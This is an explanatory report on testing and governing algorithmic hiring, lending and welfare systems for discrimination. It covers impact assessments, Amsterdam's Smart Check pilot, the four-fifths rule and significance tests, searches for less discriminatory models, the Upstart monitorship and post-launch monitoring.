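One named person should also be responsible for the whole system and have the power to switch it off. The UK guidance recommends deciding, before buying the system, who is accountable and how employees can raise concerns.

The chain can then go ahead, go ahead with conditions, redesign the software or stop. It is best to write the conditions before seeing any results, because people who have spent months on a project will be tempted to explain away a bad result. One condition might be that the software, when tested on last year's applications, produces a smaller gap between groups than the recruiters did.

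The last entry is a review date, perhaps three months after launch and then every six months. The group should meet sooner if the supplier updates the model, the job changes or different kinds of people start applying.

### What each person can see

The data scientist can check how many older trainees the records contain and whether career gaps act as a proxy for sex. The chain may have to justify any difference in outcomes between groups, so the lawyer will ask for evidence that each criterion is relevant to managing a shop. The lawyer will also ask how a disabled applicant can request an adjustment.

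The recruiter knows how colleagues work in practice. If they never read past the first fifty names, the ranking is in effect a cut-off, even if the supplier doesn't call it one. The recruiter may also know that trainees in some shops leave because of a bad supervisor, in which case "stayed for two years" partly measures how good the supervisor is.

An applicant may have seen the online form scramble a two-column résumé, or may have a career gap because of cancer treatment. Suppose the data scientist proposes asking applicants to explain career gaps. The applicant can point out that this would force people to reveal an illness, and the lawyer can explain the risk to the chain of collecting that information. If they had each filled in a separate form, the proposal might have gone through.

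### How the methods differ

European data protection law already makes many employers and lenders carry out a data protection impact assessment. The other methods differ in who uses them and how much freedom they leave:

| Method | Who answers | What they answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | Organisations planning high-risk uses of personal data | Purpose, necessity, risks to people's rights, safeguards | Consultation of the regulator if a high risk remains |
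| HUDERIA | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Open questions about context, affected people, severity, probability and remedies | A mitigation plan, or a decision not to build or use the system |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Government departments | 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation | A score that determines which safeguards are compulsory |
| UK recruitment guidance | Employers buying software | Suggested questions before and during the purchase | A choice of further checks, such as a bias audit |

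HUDERIA has four parts: an analysis of the context, consultation of the people affected, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a mitigation plan. Assessors also reflect on how their own background may limit what they notice. Organisations can skip the later parts if the context analysis shows little risk. This flexibility suits organisations of different sizes, but it also lets them leave out whatever is inconvenient, including the consultation.

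The Canadian method leaves much less choice. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department should complete the questionnaire with a multidisciplinary team at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then publish the final result. The department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, and should also involve its privacy office and diversity specialists.

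The answers on risk can add up to 169 points, and those on mitigation to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a project has 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III, "high impact". With 62 mitigation points, the department can reduce the 90 to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum. The project then drops to Level II, which has lighter requirements.

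Such a score makes projects easy to compare, but it depends heavily on how the points are distributed. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could earn none of those 10 and still qualify for the deduction. Departments that do not know the answer to a question have to choose the option with the lowest score, so on a question about risk, not knowing counts as low risk.

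The UK guidance is the most specific to hiring. In one of its examples, an employer wants to buy software that scores résumés and cover letters, and a bias audit suggests it may disadvantage disabled and neurodivergent applicants. The employer buys it anyway, but has people assess the applicants who declare a disability, and the supplier promises a new audit every six months. Having people assess these applicants is sensible, but many disabled people prefer not to tell an employer about their disability before they are hired, and the software would still score them.

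### What organisations do in practice

A checklist is the simplest form of assessment. Madaio, Vaughan, Stark and Wallach of Microsoft Research developed one for fairness because published AI principles were too abstract to apply. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), they interviewed practitioners about how they dealt with fairness problems, what they wanted from a checklist and what worried them about it, then designed the list with them over repeated rounds. They recognised that a procedure cannot by itself settle conflicts between values. For example, a checklist can remind the retail chain to choose a measure of fairness but cannot tell it which one. Because the research was about what practitioners wanted, it cannot show whether using the list reduces discrimination.

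*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. Participants reported that engineers and data scientists tended to judge a model by its output, without thinking about how it would affect customers. Designers and product managers understood customers' concerns but often could not turn them into something measurable. Colleagues also disagreed about what "fairness" meant, sometimes without noticing.

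Some participants worked on their own initiative to bridge these gaps. One data scientist worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness measures using real situations. A product manager turned regular team meetings into joint evaluations, in which everyone discussed what the model's errors would mean for users.

Others built fairness into a process their company already took seriously. At one company, management had repeatedly rejected a data scientist's fairness checklists. The team then added a few questions about fairness to the privacy assessment, which every product team had to complete before a launch. This worked, and people from other teams began offering to help. The data scientist still doubted it would last without more support from senior management.

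Most companies ignored this work in annual staff evaluations. A few motivated people did it, some in their spare time, and their coworkers expected it to be finished after one workshop. Deng and colleagues recruited only people who already worked on fairness, mostly in large companies, so cooperation is probably worse elsewhere.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. Technology's Legal Edge (2026), a legal blog, dates the publication to 31 March 2026.

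The main finding was that many employers probably let software make decisions without meaningful human involvement. They often did not realise that these decisions were automated, so they had not put the required safeguards in place. An employer that makes this mistake at the start of an assessment will underestimate the risks it goes on to assess, because it will count on a human check that hardly exists.

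The ICO's chapter *Fairness, bias and discrimination* describes an employer whose chat-based test marked candidates green, amber or red. A red mark did not necessarily rule a candidate out. But the ICO found no evidence that the employer regularly checked the results for accuracy or bias, or tracked how often recruiters offered jobs to candidates with a red mark. The employer could easily collect that last figure, which would show whether recruiters were exercising any judgement.

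Some of the ICO's findings were positive. Many employers had asked developers about bias testing, run trials or monitored their tools, in some cases with monthly bias reviews. The ICO saw no evidence of hiring managers using unapproved tools that nobody had assessed for risk. However, these employers had volunteered to talk to the ICO, which did not audit them, so the average employer may do less. The ICO also did not fully examine how employers defined a "good" candidate, although accidental discrimination often begins with that definition.

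### Does completing an assessment change anything?

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, came closest to testing this. They divided 38 university students into teams, with each member playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. In one 80-minute class, each team completed an assessment template from the Canadian government, Microsoft or the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. Half the teams assessed an AI for first-round video interviews with job candidates, and the other half assessed a general-purpose video chatbot.

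Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. Afterwards, more of them proposed specific measures instead of only naming problems. Their average concern about this kind of AI rose slightly, from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale.

The new concerns depended on the template. All five students who added stereotyping to their main worries had used Microsoft's template, which mentions it. Templates can therefore help people notice harms they would have missed, but people may overlook harms the template leaves out.

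The experiment had no group that discussed the product without a template, so the discussion itself may have caused the changes. It also measured students' opinions, not what happened to applicants. No published study appears to compare discrimination in similar hiring or credit systems with and without an assessment. Careful organisations are probably more likely to carry out assessments, which would make assessments look more effective than they are in such a comparison.

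Completed assessments can be superficial. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises a Canadian assessment of a tool that analysed employee reviews, because the assessment hardly discussed why the tool might cause harm. Many of its questions allowed only yes-or-no answers. Part of this criticism may be out of date, because the Canadian government has revised the questionnaire and its scoring several times since 2019, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024).

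Open-ended questions do not guarantee better answers. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns a machine learning system for unemployment benefits. When asked how it would keep the system to its intended purpose, the department first replied that it would follow the government's directive on automated decisions. This is nearly circular, because the directive requires the assessment. The department also described random manual checks of claims, which are a real safeguard.

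Assessors may also overlook harms that are obvious to the people affected. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared Canada's published assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency and procedural safeguards, while applicants relied on one another to guess how officials reached decisions. The assessment also did not adequately cover the effects of long waits and uncertainty on applicants. Reddit users are not typical applicants, and immigration differs from hiring, but the study shows what an employer might learn by asking job applicants.

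### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The fullest test of these precautions was in welfare, not in hiring or credit. In 2019, Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model to decide which benefit applications needed further investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with serious errors. Three news organisations later obtained the model and data on its results, and published their investigation in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

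The city took nearly every recommended precaution. It chose an interpretable model, left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It consulted academics, its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment, as well as training and work instructions to counter automation bias.

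The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and remove age. The council still asked the city to stop in March 2022, arguing that the system was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued.

Amsterdam first tested its welfare fraud model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship, compared with 13.7% of those with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had a different bias and were more likely to investigate women and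 Dutch citizens without good reason.

The developers corrected the model by reweighting the past cases it had learned from. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens more likely than others. The project team wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot that November. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

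Part of the failure was foreseeable. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model therefore flagged too many applicants, which the city could have corrected by raising the cut-off. HUDERIA's question about whether the data are representative is meant to detect this kind of mismatch. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain and, with so few applications, may have been partly due to chance.

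The list of affected groups also left out parents, and the city had not checked how the model treated them. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that the correction for nationality had widened this difference.

The city discovered the model's failure by measuring its results, first on old applications and then in a limited pilot, not through the written assessments. The assessments may still have helped, because a city that had not committed itself to fairness might never have taken those measurements. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

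### Who can stop a project?

Critics object that assessments become a formality or come too late to stop a project. Amsterdam's Smart Check shows how an assessment can come too late. Staff first presented the project to the Participation Council about two years after design began, and most elected city councillors first heard of it in the month the pilot was due to start. By then, many people had worked on it for years.

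The usual reply is that an assessment has force if someone has the authority to stop the project and outsiders take part. Amsterdam's experience supports this, more clearly for authority than for participation. The Participation Council improved the design but could only advise, and the city overruled its main objection. Groot Wassink could end the project, and had reason to because he answered to elected councillors.

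A private employer has no such councillors and would have to create the pressure itself. It could let a manager who gains nothing from a project's launch stop the project, and show the test results to a trade union or a disability organisation. It could also bring in outside experts, such as the university staff and civil society researchers listed as possible reviewers in the Government of Canada's guide to reviewing automated systems. The guide recommends consulting affected groups for all but the lowest-risk systems. Job applicants are harder to involve than benefit recipients, because they rarely have an organisation and may not want to criticise a company they hope to work for. Paying former applicants to take part might help.

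Giving outsiders a veto also has drawbacks. Paul de Koning, who managed the Amsterdam pilot, doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported the system, however well it worked. Stopping it sent the city back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions were biased against women and Dutch citizens, according to the city's own analysis. Anyone who can stop a project therefore needs to see the same figures for the process it would replace.

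## How can an organisation test for discrimination and choose a fairer system?

To get such figures, an organisation counts how many people in each group apply and how many get through. It can do this for its recruiters, for software already in use, or for a new model run on last year's applications.

### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and software selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the adverse impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. This is below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule, which is US guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

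The ratio takes no account of chance. A common check is the two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap in selection rates with the gap that luck alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall rate, 102 ÷ 400 = 25.5%. The gap is 0.09 and the bottom of the fraction is about 0.0436, so z is about 2.06. By convention, a z above 1.96 is statistically significant. If men and women had the same underlying chance of passing, a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time.

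If only 20 men and 20 women apply, and 6 men and 4 women pass, the ratio is 0.67, slightly worse than before, but z is only about 0.73. One different decision in each group would have made the rates equal.

With very large numbers, the opposite can happen. If 30% of 10,000 men and 27% of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But z is about 4.7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, and 300 more women would have passed at the men's rate.

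The two measures can disagree because the ratio shows how wide the gap is, while z shows how hard that gap is to explain by chance. Under the federal rule, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a wider one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

The four-fifths rule is especially unreliable for small employers. If 20 men and 20 women apply and everyone has a 25% chance of passing, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 65% of the time. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* found many such false alarms in simulations, and adding a significance test removed many of them. The earlier *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* warned that the rule can also lead to large errors by missing real differences.

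With 20 applicants in each group, a significance test will miss all but the largest gaps. A small employer can get a larger sample by combining several rounds of hiring for the same job, but combining different jobs can hide a gap.

Lenders also need to compare refusal rates. If a bank approves 98% of applicants in one group and 96% in another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, but the bank refuses the second group twice as often.

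### Which gap should an organisation close?

Equal selection rates are only one possible standard of fairness. Another is equal error rates, which means the model makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. A third is calibration, which means people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whatever their group.

These standards can conflict. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in group A, of whom 80 would repay, and 100 in group B, of whom 60 would. Its model gives each person a high or a low score:

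| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 80 people, of whom 72 would repay | 40 people, of whom 36 would repay |
| Low score | 20 people, of whom 8 would repay | 60 people, of whom 24 would repay |

The model is calibrated because, in both groups, 90% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers would repay. But if the lender approves all high scorers and refuses the rest, it approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. It also refuses 10% of the applicants in group A who would have repaid (8 of 80) and 40% of those in group B (24 of 60).

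The lender could equalise the selection rates at 60% by refusing 20 high scorers from group A and approving 20 low scorers from group B. It would still make 120 loans, but expected defaults would rise from 12 to 22. People with the same score would also get different decisions because of their group.

It could instead approve 45 of group B's low scorers, chosen at random, so that it refused 10% of reliable borrowers in each group. But it would then approve about 78% of the people in group B who would default, compared with 40% in group A.

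The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. In any group:

share of defaulters approved = (people who would repay ÷ people who would default) × (approved people who default ÷ approved people who repay) × share of reliable borrowers approved

The first factor is 4 in group A and 1.5 in group B. If approved borrowers default at the same rate in both groups, the second factor is the same, so the other two quantities cannot both be equal across groups. The only exceptions are trivial or ideal cases, such as a model that never approves a defaulter.

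The choice of standard therefore affects what a test finds. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers involved in US lending. One lender compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considered a model low-risk if it did not widen the historical difference between groups. The model in the table would pass that check, although it refuses 24 reliable borrowers in group B.

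Selection rates are the best starting point because an organisation can calculate them immediately. Error rates and calibration help explain a gap, but they require knowing who would have repaid or done the job well, which a lender never learns about the people it refused.

Better information could improve several measures at once. If rent payment records let the lender distinguish the 24 reliable low scorers in group B from the other 36, it could approve more applicants from that group without taking on more defaults.

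### What removing an input costs and gains

Deleting the protected characteristic alone may change nothing, though many organisations start by deleting inputs because it is easy to explain. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans in a city, and the lender can fund 1,000 of them. Eighty per cent of group A live in the north of the city, and 80% of group B live in the south. In both groups, 5% of borrowers in the north default, compared with 10% in the south.

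A model that uses only postcode will select only applicants from the north, so 800 loans go to group A and 200 to group B. The ratio is 0.25, although the model has no data on group membership. If the lender removes postcode and has no other data, it must choose at random. Both groups then get about 500 loans, but expected defaults rise from 50 to 75.

A real lender has other information, such as payment history, which might identify many of the 900 people in the south who would have repaid. Removing postcode would then reduce accuracy less. But if the remaining inputs also reveal where people live, the model can reconstruct much of the postcode effect, and removing postcode does little to narrow the gap. An organisation can find out the effect of removing an input only by retraining the model without it and measuring both accuracy and the gap.

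Black and colleagues found that most interviewees reduced bias mainly through this "drop-one" method, in which a lender removes one input at a time and retrains the model. Several engineers considered it ineffective for modern models, which combine many overlapping inputs. Some lenders also sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists by how closely each input tracks a protected characteristic and how clearly it relates to credit.

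Lenders can also make an input less precise instead of deleting it. The age of a person's oldest account helps predict default but also indicates how old the person is. A lender might therefore treat every account open for ten years or more as exactly ten years old. The model can still distinguish new borrowers from established ones, but not a 50-year-old borrower from a 75-year-old one.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

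A broader approach is to build many models and compare them. Suppose a lender's current model approves 62% of group A and 46% of group B, a ratio of 0.74. Another version approves 61% and 50%, a ratio of 0.82, and predicts default almost equally well. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the second model would approve 40 more people in group B and 10 fewer in group A.

A careful search has five steps:

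1. Decide how much accuracy the organisation would give up, before seeing any results.
2. Train many candidate models, varying the inputs, the settings and the sample of past cases.
3. Test them on cases not used in training, and discard those that are too inaccurate.
4. Choose the remaining model with the smallest gap between groups.
5. Test it again on fresh cases, because the smallest measured gap is partly luck.

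A search for a less discriminatory algorithm can succeed because different models are often equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that less discriminatory alternatives exist in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact, and that businesses should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find them.

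Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) support this idea mathematically in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They measure a model's usefulness as the share of good candidates it accepts minus a weighted share of the bad candidates it accepts. With equal weights, the lending model in the table scores 0.57, because it approves 77% of reliable borrowers and 20% of defaulters. By their formula, for any model that scores up to about 0.86 on this population, some decision rule with equal selection rates is at least as useful. Few real models predict so well that equalising selection rates must make them less useful.

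However, the proof assumes that the lender can choose people as if it knew who would repay. It shows that simple arithmetic does not rule out a fairer model, but the lender's data may not be good enough to build one. To find out, the lender has to search for such a model using real data.

Laufer and colleagues tried a simple search on two public data sets. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, repeatedly drew up to 100 of them, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates and checked it on new data. On Adult, a set of US records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, the search reduced the gap by about 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and 1.7 for logistic regression, compared with the average model. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, it reduced the gap by only 0.6 to 1.0 points. The random forests also became slightly more useful,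 while logistic regression became less useful. On German Credit, a much smaller data set that already had little disparity, the search made no significant difference.

The searches often missed the fairest model. In one random forest test on the Adult dataset, the model with the smallest gap in the first check also had the smallest gap on new data only 37% of the time. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore reject some models that later prove fairer, and Laufer and colleagues caution against punishing it for that. They also point out that a claimant who already has the lender's records can nearly always build a model that looks better on those records. A court would have to judge whether that model would also work on future applicants.

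Finding the least discriminatory model is harder. Laufer and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. But they also showed that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model that comes very close, so the difficulty is a weak reason not to search.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that can also show when no less discriminatory alternative exists among linear models, which add up weighted inputs to make a score. An alternative qualifies only if it refuses no larger share of reliable borrowers than the current model and approves no larger share of defaulters. These conditions protect profits better than a limit on overall accuracy, which would let the lender replace cheap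 mistakes with expensive ones.

The method then returns the model with the smallest gap or certifies that no linear model improves on the current one. Gillis and colleagues found less discriminatory alternatives in several consumer finance tasks. A certificate would help a lender accused of not looking for a fairer model, but it covers only linear models and the data the lender used, so a more complex model might still do better.

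A search can also miss a fairer alternative because data are limited. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test that assumes no such alternative exists and looks for evidence against that assumption. With few records, the test may find none, which would not prove that the lender's model is the fairest available.

How long an organisation should search for a less discriminatory model depends partly on cost. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The difference between the highest and lowest disparity was often about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent on average.

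They propose a stopping rule that lets an organisation show it has searched enough for a fairer model. After training each model, the organisation calculates an upper limit on the improvement it can expect from training another. It stops when that limit falls below a threshold based on the cost of training and the value of a smaller gap. Training each of their models cost about $0.00004, but their samples had only 3,000 records. A lender with millions of records would pay more per model and might find less variation between models.

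### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

In *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*, a summary of their work for an Oxford University law blog, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun ask whether an alternative has to be as accurate as the current model. Lenders in the study by Black and colleagues differed widely on this. Some compared thousands of candidate models and accepted a 1–2% drop in performance, while others accepted no drop. One interviewee recalled modellers who insisted that a change of 0.000001 in a measure of accuracy was meaningful.

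Another interviewee pointed out that such strictness is hard to defend if the same lender lets a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. Business managers usually made the final decision, and they could reject a fairer model and accept the legal risk. Interviewees said that regular examinations by regulators had motivated the work more than lawsuits had. They spoke before the federal credit regulator removed the effects test in July 2026, so lenders may now make less effort.

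The most detailed public example is Upstart, a US company whose machine-learning model assesses and prices consumer loans for banks and investors. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that the use of education data by lenders including Upstart could disadvantage graduates of colleges with mostly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but made an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model.

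Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the main tests. The firm looked for alternatives if a gap was statistically significant and the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than four-fifths. The approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, although the firm had found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race (one that is useful only or mainly because it correlates with race). Checking inputs one by one would therefore not have revealed the gap.

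Relman Colfax then compared alternatives using Upstart's own measure of error, in which a lower score is better. Two of them illustrate the choice:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in accepted loan offers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models narrowed the gap for Black applicants, and Model 4 raised the ratio to at least 0.90 for every group tested. Relman Colfax considered only Model 2 a likely substitute. The current model's average error varied by about 10 points from one set of test data to another, and Model 2's error fell within that range. Model 2 also predicted default alone as well as the current model did.

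In a separate test, the firm trained a simplified version of the model and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This suggests that small performance differences during development may not last, although the firm had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

Upstart objected that two models should be compared on the same test data. If one is consistently better, the difference is real, even if both scores vary between data sets. Accuracy is particularly important to Upstart because the company depends on capital from banks and investors. Upstart maintained that the proposed approach would unacceptably reduce its models' accuracy.

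Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), says that a real difference in performance can still be too small to matter. Developers build the current model to score as well as possible on one measure, so a fairer model will usually score slightly worse on it. A lender that accepts no drop in that score will rarely switch, however elaborate its tests.

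Upstart has the better statistical argument, because comparing models on the same data removes variation that affects both equally. But the result does not show whether the difference matters to the business. The 3.6% fall in profit is more relevant, and investors would probably notice it. That figure is uncertain, because it rests on the assumption that the current model predicts perfectly, and the analysis suggested that the model overestimated defaults. A lender could avoid much of this dispute by deciding in advance how much profit it would give up for a given reduction in the gap.

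Upstart did not adopt Model 2 because it had updated its own model before the analysis was finished. It accepted nearly all the other recommendations, including tests before every update and the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It also developed a different search method, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model looks for disparities and feeds them back to the first during training. Upstart planned to use this method for approval gaps mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80. Relman Colfax did not verify how well the method works.

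### Is it unequal treatment to choose a model by its results for each group?

The objection that balancing results is itself unequal treatment also applies to this search. A lender that chooses a model because it approves more Black applicants has taken race into account, and it may refuse someone the old model would have approved, like the 10 people in group A in the earlier example.

A lender can reply that the new model still applies the same rule to everyone and has no data on anyone's race. The lender also chooses the model before it knows who will be affected, unlike New Haven with its firefighters' exam, and no applicant has a right to be judged by a particular one of several almost equally accurate models. By contrast, approving low scorers from group B while refusing high scorers from group A makes a person's group part of the decision about them.

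This distinction is persuasive, but some methods fall between the two. Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and used graduates' average income instead. It then adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had, on average, the same graduate income as other colleges. This adjustment is easier to challenge than a choice between two models because it depends on the racial make-up of an applicant's college, though not on the applicant's own race.

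Black and colleagues found that many lenders, fearing such challenges, keep data on race from the people who build models and give it only to a separate testing team. Sometimes the builders could not see the test results, so they learned that a model had failed but not how to fix it. One lender gave its builders a tool that estimated bias without revealing individual data, but limited how often they could use it because repeated tests might indirectly reveal the group data.

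Black and colleagues disagree with the lenders' view that using group data in development is generally unlawful, but the legal uncertainty has practical effects. A reasonable compromise is to use group data only to compare finished candidate systems, never as an input, and to let builders see the overall results.

### Getting data on protected characteristics

An organisation cannot calculate selection rates by race or disability unless it knows applicants' race or disability status. The most direct solution is to ask them. The organisation can make the questions voluntary and store the answers where recruiters and loan officers cannot see them. But many people will not answer, as in the pymetrics data, and those who do may differ from those who do not.

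US lenders often infer race instead. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which starts from the racial make-up of people with a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

probability of a group, given surname and area ∝ probability of the group, given surname × share of the group's members who live in the area

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The weights are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for Black and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for white, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 2.4 ÷ (2.4 + 0.4), or about 86%.

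The method will misclassify some people, such as a Black applicant with a common English surname in a mostly white suburb. Random errors shrink the measured gap. If a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.67. If 20% of the people in each inferred group belong to the other, the measured rates are 56% and 44%, and the ratio rises to 0.79. Non-random errors could also exaggerate a gap. For example, the method identifies Black people most easily in segregated neighbourhoods, whose residents may also have lower credit scores.

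BISG is therefore better for estimating averages in large groups than for labelling individuals. Relman Colfax did not assess results for Native American or multiracial applicants because the estimates were too unreliable. Surnames and addresses reveal very little about disability. Black and colleagues add that lenders have less reason to ask borrowers directly because regulators have accepted inferred data.

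The GDPR gives special protection to data about ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, so European organisations face fewer legal limits when testing for gaps by sex or age. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. Developers must restrict access to the data, not pass it to others, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The 2026 amendment kept strict conditions on this use.

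These limits protect people from misuse of their data, but they also make some discrimination hard to find. An employer that has never asked about ethnic origin cannot test for a racial gap until it collects the data or gets help from someone who has it.

### Monitoring after launch

A model that passes its tests can still develop a gap between groups later, as Amsterdam's welfare model did during its pilot. Relman Colfax recommends testing models regularly while they are in use and before each update. An organisation should also check who applies, because advertising that reaches few Black borrowers can make approval rates look equal.

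How often an organisation should test depends mainly on how many decisions it makes. In the first hiring example, 200 applicants of each sex were just enough for a significant result. If only 50 of each apply per month, one month's applicants give a z of only about 1.03 at the same selection rates, so the employer would need about four months of data. It could check the figures monthly for sudden changes and run a formal test every four months, or sooner if the supplier changes the model.

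Frequent tests create false alarms. An employer that tests a fair system on new data every month at the usual 5% significance level has a 46% chance of getting at least one significant result in a year. It should therefore confirm a surprising result on new applications, or set a stricter level in advance, before it makes a major change.

The thresholds also need to be in writing before launch. An organisation could adapt Upstart's two levels as follows:

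| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Ratio of 0.90 or higher | Continue, but investigate a significant gap if it affects many people |
| Ratio between 0.80 and 0.90, and statistically significant | Look for the cause and search for a fairer model |
| Ratio below 0.80, and significant again on new data | Suspend the model unless the organisation can justify the gap and has found no suitable alternative |
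| A clear fault, such as software that cannot read some disabled applicants' forms | Stop using the affected part immediately and reassess the people it rejected |

These thresholds are a starting point, and meeting them does not guarantee legal protection. A lender also needs a threshold for interest rates, which cannot be tested by comparing approval rates. Relman Colfax used the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average interest rates divided by the standard deviation for all borrowers. The standard deviation measures how widely rates vary. The firm treated a value above 0.30 as large enough to matter. If the average rates were 14% and 12% and the standard deviation was 5 percentage points, the value would be 0.40.

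Outcomes take longer to monitor, because a borrower may not default for years. To learn about people it would normally refuse, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see how many repay. This would cost some money in defaults, but it could reveal that the model underestimates how likely one group is to repay.

Withdrawing a model can make decisions less fair. If the software has a ratio of 0.78 and the recruiters who would replace it have a ratio of 0.70, suspending the software would widen the gap. The organisation might do better to keep it for a short, fixed period while building a better model, and have people review applicants just below the cut-off during that time.

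## What should be recorded, and do records help?

A lender may be right to keep using a flawed model while it builds a better one, but a year later it will struggle to explain that choice unless somebody wrote down the reasons. Records let an organisation check its past decisions, and let regulators and courts check them too. Supporters also hope, though this is harder to establish, that having to write down a problem makes people more likely to notice it and deal with it.

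### What goes in the file

| Part of the file | What to write down | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system predicts, for which decisions, and which uses to avoid | Managers who want to use it for something new |
| Data sources | Where the past cases came from, who labelled them, and which groups are scarce | Developers who retrain the model |
| Test results by group | Numbers of applicants, selection and error rates, dates, and how the organisation knew people's group | Testers, regulators and courts |
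| Alternatives considered | The accuracy and gap of each option, including the rejected ones | Lawyers who must show that the organisation looked for a fairer model |
| Mitigation chosen | What changed, and why | Later developers, who might otherwise undo it |
| Approval | Who agreed, when, on what conditions, and who disagreed | Senior managers and auditors |
| Version history | What changed in each version, and its dates of use | Anyone who investigates a past decision |
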